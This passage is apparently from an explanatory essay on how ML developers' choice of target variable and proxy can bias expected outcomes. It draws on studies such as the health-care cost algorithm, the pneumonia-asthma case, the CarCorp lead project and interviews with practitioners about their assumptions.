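# Consulting stakeholders to find bias in what AI developers expect a model to output

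## What does it mean for an expected outcome to be biased?

Developers decide what a machine-learning model should output before they train or test it. They choose the outcome it should predict and the past cases that count as correct answers. These beliefs and prescriptions are the model's expected outcomes. They can favour some people over others, and one way to check for this is to consult people who had no part in forming them.

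An employer might want software to pick out "good" applicants for its sales staff. It may have personable people in mind, but Passi and Barocas observe in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) that personability is hard to define and harder to measure, whereas sales figures are easy to monitor. So the employer defines a good employee as one who sells a lot, and the task becomes predicting how much each applicant would sell. The resulting model may predict sales very well, but whether high sales make someone a good employee is a separate question, which the employer answered, perhaps without noticing, when it chose sales as the measure.

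Being a good employee is the construct, meaning what the developers care about but cannot observe directly. Annual sales are the target variable, the recorded quantity that they train the model to predict. Sales are also a proxy because they stand in for the construct. A label is the output recorded as correct for one case, such as the sales figure on file for a past employee. Problem formulation means turning a practical goal into a task with a defined target variable, population and use.

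A stakeholder is anyone who shapes a model, uses it or is affected by it. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software package for assessing fairness, separates direct stakeholders, who use or operate a system, from indirect ones, who do neither but could be harmed by it. In the hiring model, recruiters are direct stakeholders, while applicants and the current sales staff, whose records supply the labels, are indirect ones. Consultation means asking such people for judgements that can change the developers' decisions, while leaving those decisions to the developers. This definition excludes binding votes and surveys that nobody intends to act on.

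Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic error. Fairlearn avoids the word and defines unfairness by its harm to people, because the causes of unfairness are hard to tell apart. For the purposes of consultation, an expected outcome is biased when it systematically favours some people over others and the model's purpose does not justify the difference. Much of the disagreement is about whether the purpose justifies the difference.

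### What a test can check

Guo, Gotz and Wang, in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (2026), offer a notation that locates the difficulty. Y∗ is the target outcome, the construct as stakeholders conceive it, which appears nowhere in the data. U is the set of outcomes that the data do contain. Developers build the proxy Y from those recorded outcomes with a function g:

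Y = g(U)

They then train a model f to predict Y from X, the features known about each case. In one of their examples, Y∗ is having long COVID, and U holds diagnostic codes or survey answers. For the employer, U might hold sales, customer complaints and length of service. The function g keeps only the sales, and X is whatever a job application contains.

Defining g can involve several choices that go unnoticed. In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) imagines a firm that uses past salary to represent "employee quality" and average salary over three years to represent past salary. Existing pay gaps by sex and race would then become differences in "quality" without anyone having decided that they should.

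Developers can check f by holding back some cases, comparing its predictions with the recorded Y and counting the errors. To check g the same way, they would need Y∗ values to compare with g(U), and if they had those values, they would not have needed a proxy. Guo and colleagues therefore rely on people who know the field to judge the relevance of Y, and use the computer only to measure how well f predicts it.

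Some simple algebra shows what follows. Suppose someone could express an employee's true worth on the same scale as sales. The model's real error for any one person then has two parts:

f(X) − Y∗ = (f(X) − Y) + (Y − Y∗)

The first part is the prediction error, and the other is the proxy error. An ordinary test measures only the prediction error. Two equally good employees might sell 100 and 80 units because the first has a richer territory. A model that predicts 100 and 80 has no prediction error, yet it ranks the first employee well above the second. The whole gap of 20 is proxy error, and testing the model on a thousand more employees from the same territories would not reveal it. Passi and Barocas write that when the training and test data share the same mislabelling, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes".

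That is a little too strong, because developers can sometimes find indirect evidence about g. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat validity, meaning whether a model estimates what it is meant to estimate, as a matter of degree that people support with several kinds of evidence. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns one kind into a statistical test. The developers name a quantity that the model should not predict, such as race, and compare the model's average error on it with its average error on each acceptable proxy, after calibrating the predictions to each outcome. If the model predicts race about as well as it predicts success, they should reconsider how they formulated the problem. On admissions data, Coston could establish that a model predicted the acceptable outcomes better than it predicted gender, but could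 not establish the same for race. Failing the test is inconclusive, and passing it is evidence only about the quantity that the developers thought to name.

Agreement with other models is weaker evidence than it looks. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably agree with those of other tools built on arrests, and that this would give a false sense of security because they would all share the error of using arrests as a proxy for reoffending.

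### How the choice of target can produce unfairness

Passi and Barocas describe three ways in which the choice of a target variable can leave one group worse off.

The quality itself may be unevenly distributed across groups. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that choice puts them at a disadvantage even where they outperform their colleagues in other respects. The disadvantage remains even if the attendance records are flawless and the predictions exact, so that prediction error and proxy error are both zero. The model's scores would look the same under each of three possibilities that Passi and Barocas raise: the employer has a sound reason for such a target, picked it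 on purpose to screen people out, or overlooked another target that would serve the business equally well with less harm.

A target can also be measured less accurately for some groups than for others. The best-known example is a US health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. Madden (2012), in *Performance-Support Bias and the Gender Pay Gap among Stockbrokers*, found the same problem in sales figures, even though they are counts of money. She studied two large American brokerages that paid trained brokers entirely by commission, under a fixed formula. Women's median pay was 18.4 percent below men's at one firm and 20 percent below at the other. When a broker left for a job elsewhere, managers gave that broker's accounts to colleagues, and Madden used these transfers as a natural experiment. Women received accounts with poorer commission histories, but they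 sold as much as men when their accounts had equivalent histories.

The commissions partly reflected what managers had given each broker to work with, so a model that predicted them accurately would have ranked women, on average, below equally capable men. The data cover only 1994 to 1996 and are poor evidence about brokerages today, but they are good evidence that a figure nobody disputes can still mismeasure a group. Madden, who was the plaintiffs' expert witness in the lawsuits that produced the data, reports that the firms never challenged the natural experiment.

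The remaining possibility is that the available features predict the target less accurately for some people than for others. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which Barocas and Selbst prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives the example of employers who put weight on a university's reputation. That reputation may reveal little about job skills, and members of some protected groups graduate from the favoured universities at lower rates, so employers overlook capable people among them more often. Developers can find this difference in prediction error by counting errors separately for each group, provided that the labels are sound, but they have not always done so. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, sampled 200 research papers on language and image models from 2017 to 2021 and found that results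 by group were rare and fairness analyses absent.

### Unrepresentative data and poor fit

A biased expected outcome is easy to confuse with other faults that need different repairs. One is unrepresentative data. Barocas and Selbst note that if a firm has employed few older people, its records will contain few examples of older employees who excel, and a model trained on those records is unlikely to learn what distinguishes them. More records of older employees would help. Another fault is poor fit, where the model is too crude or lacks the features it needs, and so makes avoidable errors on Y. Better training or better features would help. Neither repair changes g, so ten times as many sales records would give the two brokerages a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

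*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) distinguishes label bias, where the recorded label is a distorted version of the fair one, from measurement bias, where the features are distorted. Under these definitions, an unfair interview score used as an input is measurement bias, while an unfair sales record used as the target is label bias.

A developer often cannot tell from the outputs alone which fault is present. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked with 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the truth, then distorted them by a known amount, raising men's scores and lowering women's. They trained models on the distorted scores and compared the predictions for male- and female-presenting versions of the same application. Their formula predicted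 that a model would reproduce about 91 percent of the inserted gap, and the measured gaps broadly matched this. They had left gender out of the inputs, but it could be inferred almost perfectly from the numerical representations of the application texts.

More surprisingly, they found that a model trained on undistorted scores still rated the male-presenting version 0.64 points lower, give or take 0.56. The labels could not be at fault, since the researchers had defined them as correct. The probable cause was missing information, because models with fuller information about applicants' past performance showed almost no gap. Isley and colleagues suggest that missing information may also explain why Amazon's internal hiring algorithm marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which most accounts attribute to biased hiring decisions in the past. If so, a developer who assumed the usual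 explanation might have spent months correcting labels that were sound.

Developers also can't count on a fairness constraint, a rule that forces a model's results to be more equal across groups, to make up for a bad target. In a simulated lending case in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), every such constraint failed except leaving group membership out of the inputs, because the others relied on the mismeasured target. Leaving it out worked because group membership affected nothing in the simulation except the faulty measurement. In real applications, group membership rarely affects only the measurement, as the admissions texts show.

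### Factual assumptions and value judgements

The employer who chose sales believed that sales figures track how well a person sells, a factual assumption that evidence like Madden's can refute. The employer also believed that selling well is what makes an employee good, which no data set can refute. Barocas and Selbst told the commission that there are usually many ways to define "good", that reasonable people will disagree about them, and that each can affect protected groups differently.

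Jacobs and Wallach make a similar distinction. When people agree on what a construct means but not on how to measure it, they are arguing about the assumptions used to turn it into a number. Disagreements about what the construct means are about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about those openly, since the people a system affects can hardly join an argument conducted in mathematics.

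They also accept that values enter into measurement, so one decision can contain both kinds of question. Coston describes an algorithm that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the proxy was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which included honest mistakes. How many inaccurate claims are dishonest is a question of fact, but even an exact answer would not settle the value question of how many honest claimants the department may fairly investigate to catch one cheat.

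Both a factual assumption and the criticism of it need evidence. The standard example is the assumption that arrests track crime. Passi and Barocas describe arrests as a racially biased record of crime. Fogliato and colleagues tested the assumption for violent offences in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). The chance that an offence led to an arrest varied widely with the type of crime and the place, which makes arrests a worse proxy. But for assault and robbery it was generally higher for White offenders, the reverse of what the usual criticism would predict. The estimated effect of race also changed with the sample of crimes studied. A developer who adjusted arrest data for the expected bias without checking for it could have made the error worse.

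There is nothing comparable to look up for a value judgement. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, complains that machine-learning researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave their value assumptions implicit. Cooper recommends stating those too, then varying them to see whether the conclusions still hold. For example, an employer could rank the same applicants once by predicted sales and once by predicted repeat custom. If the order barely changes, it matters little which measure the employer uses, but if older applicants move sharply up the list, the employer has to justify its choice.

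Stakeholders can help with either kind of correction, by reporting facts or by questioning the standard. If a saleswoman reports that managers give the best accounts to their friends, the developers can check her report against the account records. She might also object that a good employee is one who refuses to sell customers what they do not need. The records cannot settle that objection, so the employer has to decide whether to change its idea of a good employee, and it owes her a reason if it decides not to.

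## How can a wrong choice of target harm one group?

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-documented case, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programs give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and places are limited because the help is expensive. The industry estimated that such tools covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

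The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the next year. The health system automatically nominated patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy for need because sicker patients usually cost more, and one aim of the program was to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

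Obermeyer and colleagues had the patients' medical records as well as the algorithm's inputs and scores, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

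Yet the cost predictions were about right for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs in the following year averaged 35,541 dollars for Black patients and 34,059 for White patients. The gap in illness arose because Black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. For possible explanations, Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on transport, job and child-care demands, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

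### What changed with a different target

The researchers then trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest. The table gives these patients' share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions, and the percentage of these patients who were Black.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3 percent |
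|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Ranking patients by illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but the selected patients accounted for a smaller part of the hospital's spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated enrolment in the program, which took fewer patients than the top 3 percent. If the hospital had enrolled the patients with the highest predicted costs, 17.2 percent of them would have been Black. If it had enrolled those with the most predicted chronic conditions, 29.2 percent would have been. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Doctors had the final say on many of these places, but they did little to correct the bias in the scores. Picking at random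 among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference is well within chance.

The same study reports a larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, from a separate exercise in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This rise measures how far the scores departed from a ranking by illness. None of the models they trained on a new target came close to 46.5 percent.

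The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together, they replaced cost as the target with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

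The journal article did not name the product, but the trade publication Government Technology identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. On 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue, two New York regulators wrote to the company's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In the letter, they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported.

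### Exact predictions with unequal thresholds

Suppose doctors could score each patient's need for care in units. In group A, each unit of need leads to 1,000 dollars of spending. Group B has poorer access to care, so each unit leads to only 700 dollars. A program admits everyone whose predicted spending is at least 8,000 dollars, and every prediction is correct.

A patient in group A qualifies at a need of 8, because 8 × 1,000 = 8,000. A patient in group B qualifies only at a need of about 11.4, because 8,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 11.4. Someone in group B with a need of 10 costs 7,000 dollars and does not get a place, while a healthier person in group A does. The prediction error is zero for both, so developers who checked the errors separately for each group would find nothing wrong.

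Changing the threshold for both groups does not remove the disparity. At 7,000 dollars, group A qualifies at a need of 7 and group B at a need of 10, and at any shared threshold a patient in group B has to be about 1.43 times as ill as one in group A to qualify. The program could admit both groups at a need of 8 by setting a lower threshold of 5,600 dollars for group B, but to find that number the developers would have to measure need itself.

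Whether the cost target is biased depends on the purpose of the program. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to know what patients will cost, so accurate cost predictions serve it well. Cost is harder to defend as a target for care management. Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programs do not generally reduce costs. They mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care. Even need is a stand-in for benefit, since health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. That assumption fails for a very ill patient whom extra nursing cannot help.

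### When past decisions change the outcomes

A target can also mislead when it is the right kind of quantity and the records are correct. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a 1995 case in which Rich Caruana was part of a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Caruana's neural network predicted deaths well. But a simpler model, built from readable rules and trained on the same data, included the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors explained that this was likely because they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. A hospital that relied on the predictions might have turned away asthmatic patients, even though earlier ones had survived because they were admitted.

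Decision dependency is the effect of past decisions on the outcomes recorded in the data. Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models allow for this effect when they write prediction code, in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* In their notation for the problem, X stands for the features known about a person. T is 1 if the person received the intervention and 0 if not. Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome the person would have had without the intervention. E[… | X] means the average among people with features X.

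Someone who is deciding whether to intervene needs to know E[Y(0) | X], the risk if nobody does anything. A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], which mixes the outcomes of people who received help with those of people who did not:

E[Y | X] = Pr(T = 0 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 0] + Pr(T = 1 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 1]

In an invented example, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate and which families to offer services. The target is whether the hotline receives another report about the same child within six months. Among town families with a certain set of features, 75 percent receive services. The hotline receives a new report about 10 percent of the families with services and about 40 percent of those without. If the two sets of families are otherwise alike, the whole group's risk without services is 40 percent, but the recorded rate is only 0.25 × 40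 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5 percent.

Now suppose that services are scarce in the countryside, and only 20 percent of rural families receive them. There are new reports about 10 percent of those families and 30 percent of the rest, so the recorded rate for rural families is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 percent. A model trained on these records would rank rural families as riskier than town families, at 26 percent against 17.5 percent. Yet town families would be worse off without services, at 40 percent against 30 percent. If staff followed the model, they would move services away from the town families, whose recorded rate is lower because the services had been working.

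#### Training on untreated cases

The usual repair is to train the model only on people who did not receive the intervention. Zhang and Coston justify it in two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step assumes conditional ignorability, which means that among people with the same features X, whether someone received services is unrelated to what would have happened to them without services. The second step holds because an untreated person's recorded outcome is their outcome without treatment. The method also needs overlap, which means that some people with each relevant set of features went untreated. If the hotline investigates every report about an injured baby, it has no untreated cases from which to estimate the risk to such babies.

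The repair gives the correct 40 percent for the town families only because the example assumed that the treated and untreated families were alike. Suppose instead that staff offered services to the families that sounded most desperate on the telephone, and that nobody recorded how they sounded. If 60 percent of those families would have had a new report without services, the true risk for the whole group is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 percent, but a model trained on the untreated families would still predict 40 percent.

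Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, describe this assumption as untestable. They considered it plausible for their child-welfare data, reasoning that the recorded variables captured most of the information the call screeners used, a claim that a call screener is well placed to confirm or dispute.

Coston and colleagues also show that testing models against recorded outcomes can favour the wrong one. If the recorded rate is 17.5 percent, a model that predicts 17.5 percent looks perfect, while a model that correctly predicts a 40 percent risk without services looks badly wrong. Fairness adjustments can go wrong for the same reason. When the researchers used an existing method to make results more equal across groups on the recorded outcomes, the groups became less equal on the outcomes they would have had without intervention.

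Correcting for past decisions does not fix other faults in the target. Zhang and Coston point out that a model of what patients would cost without a care program is still a model of cost. New hotline reports are also a doubtful proxy for risk to a child. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with a research fellowship program, Coston explains that families of colour and poorer families are more likely to be reported, whatever the underlying risk to the child. The corrected 40 percent is therefore the chance of another report, and it may overstate the danger to a child in a poor family.

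### Target specification bias

Tal groups these problems under a broader term, target specification bias, which is a mismatch between the target as decision-makers define it and as the labels represent it. In the pneumonia case, the doctors wanted to know who would die if every patient received the same care, but the labels recorded who actually died.

The term covers cases where the label and the construct are different kinds of thing, as when cost is used for need. It also covers cases where they are the same kind of thing under different conditions, such as actual deaths and deaths under equal care. Tal distinguishes both from clerical mistakes and inaccurate medical tests, because the mismatch would remain even if every label were correct. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Tal adds that better data tend to make the bias more pronounced. Asthmatic patients really did have a lower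 death rate, so more accurate records would have made that pattern clearer.

A biopsy for skin cancer may be highly reliable, but doctors in the United States typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage, so the data may include few early cases in Black patients. A doctor deciding whom to refer wants to know what diagnosis each patient would receive if diagnosis were equally reliable for everyone.

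Tal argues that it confuses the labels with the target they stand in for to say that machine learning is meant to predict the world as it is, and that a model which does so is accurate. This argument is convincing for decisions about treatment, but not for some other uses. A hospital that wants to know how many pneumonia deaths to expect next winter, under its usual care, should use the recorded deaths. A model trained on those deaths could be sound for that forecast but dangerous for deciding whom to admit.

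Tal proposes a remedy from the science of measurement. Physicists define the second by a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, a condition no laboratory can create. They estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal, for example by varying the density of the atoms and calculating what the frequency would be at zero density. They then include the remaining uncertainty when they report the clock's accuracy. Tal wants developers to report a model's accuracy in the same way, against the target that decision-makers intend. This would also change how people think about fairness. Raising the predicted risk for asthmatic patients makes the model both fairer and more accurate when measured against the doctors' target, even though the model then fits the recorded deaths less well.

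The comparison with clocks is limited, as Tal partly acknowledges. Physicists agree on what a second is, but patients, doctors, insurers and administrators may define the same medical target differently. Someone must also decide which conditions to hold equal. For example, Tal observes that it would make little sense to allocate resources to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults. For such disagreements, Tal recommends "an inclusive consultation regarding the precise aims of prediction".

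Tal's argument also limits what we can conclude from the health-cost case. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that biases in labels are fixable, and the 84 percent reduction supports that conclusion. For this program, the number of active chronic conditions was a much better target than cost, but it still wasn't the same as need, because it depends partly on past care. Good treatment keeps a condition from flaring up, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

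### Choosing among several reasonable targets

Often there is no single correct target. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice matters when several targets are defensible. They used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, with the same three targets: total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions.

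The researchers compared the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 percent. On most measures of costs and illness, the models differed by less than five percentage points, but the share of Black patients differed by more than ten. A developer who looked only at the usual performance figures might have concluded that the choice of target hardly mattered.

Developers can also combine targets. Watson-Daniels and colleagues put the three predictions on a common scale and took a weighted average, where the weights are zero or more and add up to one:

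score = α₁ × (total cost) + α₂ × (avoidable cost) + α₃ × (chronic conditions)

They then searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. The best weights were 0.05 for total cost, 0 for avoidable cost and 0.95 for chronic conditions, which is close to using illness alone.

The weights can also change decisions about individuals. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call a case ambiguous if the decision about it can change between acceptable models. When they varied the weights on the three targets, nearly 5 percent of cases were ambiguous. When they kept one target and varied only the model, allowing slightly less accurate ones, between about 1 and 2 percent were. These figures come from one data set and simple linear models, so they may not carry over to other settings. Still, the choice of target affected more people in this study than the choice of model, where developers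 commonly spend their effort.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which helps decide which homeless people receive housing first. It gives equal weight to three outcomes by adding together the predicted chances that, within a year, a person will receive inpatient mental health care, enter jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times. All three depend on contact with hospitals or the police, so someone who avoids both could score low while being in great danger.

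When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10 percent of patients, more than half of those selected stayed on the list under every combination of weights. They argue that such stability is a strong justification for a decision, and that a low share of stable cases may call for more deliberation about the choice. But if all the targets understate the needs of people with poor access to care, a person can be wrongly excluded under every combination.

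### What data analysis can expose

Some of the faults in this section are easier to find from data alone than others. An analyst can expose a bad proxy if the records contain a second measure that is closer to the construct. The makers of the health-cost algorithm had such a measure, since they were able to repeat the study on their own patients. But somebody still had to think of comparing how ill patients with the same score were. Where no better measure exists, as with unreported harm to children, developers depend on people who know what the records leave out.

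Analysis is also good at showing how much the choice among known targets matters. It can identify which patients gain or lose a place and count how many belong to each group, but it cannot test a target that nobody has proposed or recorded.

Decision dependency is the hardest to find from data. A readable model may show an odd rule, as the pneumonia model did, but the rule about asthma accurately described the records. Tal notes that more data from the same hospital would not have revealed the error, because the hospital would have kept treating asthmatic patients the same way. Withholding their special treatment would have settled the question but put them at unacceptable risk. The doctors could explain the rule because they had made the decisions behind it. Similarly, a call screener who mentions that she opens a case when the caller sounds frightened gives the developers a reason to doubt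 ignorability that they could not have found in data that does not record callers' fear.

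## Where do developers' expectations come from, and why do they go unexamined?

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues point out in *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) that developers of predictive models can rarely follow the traditional account of measurement, in which a researcher names a construct, designs a way to measure it and only then collects data. Developers usually have to reuse data collected for another purpose, so they look for a target that the data can support. Their expectations of a model depend heavily on which target they find.

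### How one target changed during a project

Passi and Barocas observed such a search during fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked on the data science team from June to November 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. They describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected details online from people who wanted a car loan but had low credit scores or little credit history. CarCorp sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

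A project manager wanted to improve the quality of sales leads so that car dealers would keep buying them. Some of his colleagues thought quality depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. But they all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and the business team narrowed this to whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve one.

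The data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions for that, but they found too few. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads that year, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, because they gained little by doing so. The data scientists advised the business team to start collecting this information. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

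They turned to credit scores, which they knew mattered to dealers. The law prevented CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without a person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about 10 percent of its leads and hoped to predict the range for the rest. The ranges from different suppliers overlapped (one might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500), so a data scientist had to reconcile them before he could use them as labels. The business analysts told him that market research and word of mouth suggested a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of a loan. He could therefore simply sort most of the ranges into two groups, above and below 500, and a good lead came to mean someone with a score above 500.

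Even this did not work. Many people were between 476 and 525, and the best models separated those above 500 from those below it only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist could not tell whether the data would be useful without paying for it first. The company halted the project two months later.

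Nobody in this account intended to exclude people with scores below 500. Each change had a practical reason, such as missing records or overlapping ranges, but together they made a large difference to borrowers. Most people would have reached at least the dealer most willing to finance them under the matching plan, but under the credit-score plan, someone with a score of 480 would have reached none, even if some dealers had financed such people before.

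Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. Matching would have reproduced the dealers' existing preferences, including any prejudices, whereas the credit-score rule might have encouraged dealers to consider people unlike those they had financed. Someone had to decide which of these concerns mattered more, but the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the system, and Passi and Barocas describe no conversation with a borrower.

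This is a single project that never reached the public, so any harm is hypothetical, but Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company. The company stopped this project because the model was inaccurate. If credit scores had been easy to predict, the team would have had no obvious reason to question whether 500 was the right cutoff.

### Making do with the available data

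Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, to understand how they construct their targets. They asked about past projects and gave the data scientists a hypothetical target to construct. The concepts the data scientists had to predict were often vague, such as the "authenticity" of a student's writing. They would try one target, judge it, and then adjust or replace it. The researchers call this bricolage, a term from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss for making things out of whatever is at hand.

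They judged targets by five criteria:

- validity
- simplicity
- predictability, or how well a model can predict the target from the available features
- portability, or whether the target can be used in other settings
- resource requirements, such as the time and money it takes to obtain the data

When a target fell short, the data scientists reformulated it using one of five strategies. One is swapping, or replacing the target with another. Guerdan and colleagues give CarCorp's change of target as an example. Another is composing, or combining several outcomes into one target. For example, a school that wants to find struggling students might combine absences with failed courses. If no strategy was good enough, the data scientists sometimes gave up the project.

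These criteria compete, and a failure of validity is the easiest to overlook. Developers quickly notice when a model predicts badly or the data cost too much, but they get no such warning when a target misrepresents the construct. A developer who keeps swapping targets until nothing seems wrong is therefore likely to give up some validity. This is an inference from the interviews, which did not measure how valid the final targets were.

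Guerdan and colleagues take a more sympathetic view of bricolage. The data scientists often admitted that their targets were imperfect, and some found good solutions that they probably would not have reached through top-down planning. The researchers are more critical of proposals for better measurement that assume developers can plan everything in advance. The same criticism applies to consulting stakeholders only at the start. If CarCorp had asked borrowers then what makes a good lead, the borrowers could not have objected to the 500 threshold, because nobody had thought of it yet.

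Few software tools help developers construct a target. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two systems designed for this, and most toolkits, including those for fairness, are for use after developers have chosen a target. Teams that create labels from scratch have more freedom, but they don't always plan how to label. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier interviews with another 15 data scientists, which found that some teams wrote their labelling rules in advance, while others revised them along the way or made them up as they went.

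### Why assumptions persist

Writing down assumptions and returning to them later seldom works for developers. To find out why, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly engineers, data scientists and managers, for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*. They asked the practitioners how they handle assumptions at work, then had them criticise passages from the documentation of three large language models.

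Some practitioners thought of assumptions as givens that exist before the work begins. One developer, whose most basic assumption was that "human behavior can be modeled with numbers", compared such assumptions to axioms, without which there would be no work to do. Practitioners seldom examine such assumptions because the whole project depends on them. Sometimes a person with authority approves the assumption and it becomes a requirement, or the team lists it as a limitation and continues working.

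Others thought of assumptions as part of particular steps, such as checking the data or meeting a business objective. These assumptions are easier to identify, but also easier to excuse. One scientist said the team lacked "the bandwidth to check each and everything", and that a team may look less closely at data about a demographic group when the data match its expectations. A labelling error that fits the developers' own experience could therefore go unnoticed.

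Most practitioners looked for assumptions only when something surprised them. A technical lead described taking some things for granted until a model performed much better than expected, and then the team went back to look for a mistake. Another practitioner said that teams usually investigate only when results affect the business unexpectedly. This habit can catch errors in the data, but it does little to catch a biased target. The health-cost algorithm predicted costs accurately, as its makers intended, so its results gave them no reason to look again.

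Formal procedures did not necessarily make people think harder. A designer who worked with state organisations described a questionnaire for assessing the risks of AI systems. The designer's colleagues complained that a team could propose a horrific system and still pass, as long as it wrote a plan for controlling the risks. Another practitioner wanted software that would check every assumption automatically and produce a score.

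Written records were also unreliable. One technical lead would rewrite an assumption several times to make it short and clear, and later forget what it originally meant. People also skipped records written by other departments. A lead data scientist who used language models went straight to the technical documents and dismissed the safety reports as "terms and conditions".

Mothilal and colleagues propose that developers write out each assumption together with the conclusion it supports. They illustrate this with the documentation of PaLM 2, a language model from Google, in which the developers answered "No" to a question about whether they had prioritised any perspectives or groups when choosing annotators, the people who label data. If the developers aimed to hire inclusively, that answer could rest on several assumptions. They may have had a particular idea of what inclusion means. They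 may have thought that favouring some groups would be worse than doing nothing, or that a group of annotators will be inclusive if nobody is given priority. If these assumptions were written out, an outsider could dispute the first two as value judgements and check the last against the list of people hired, which the one-word answer doesn't allow.

The interviews probably show more careful practice than usual, because the researchers chose the 22 participants from 52 volunteers and looked for people with substantial experience or close involvement in responsible machine learning. They added the documentation exercise because they recognized that direct questions can miss unconscious assumptions. Even in that exercise, many participants spent more time on the computational steps than on the reasoning behind them.

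### The pull of targets that are easy to predict

At CarCorp, trying a new target took weeks. Automated tools can now train and test a model in seconds, so developers can consider many more targets. Guo and colleagues studied what people do with this freedom in an experiment with 48 students in science and technical fields. All had some training in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to real problems.

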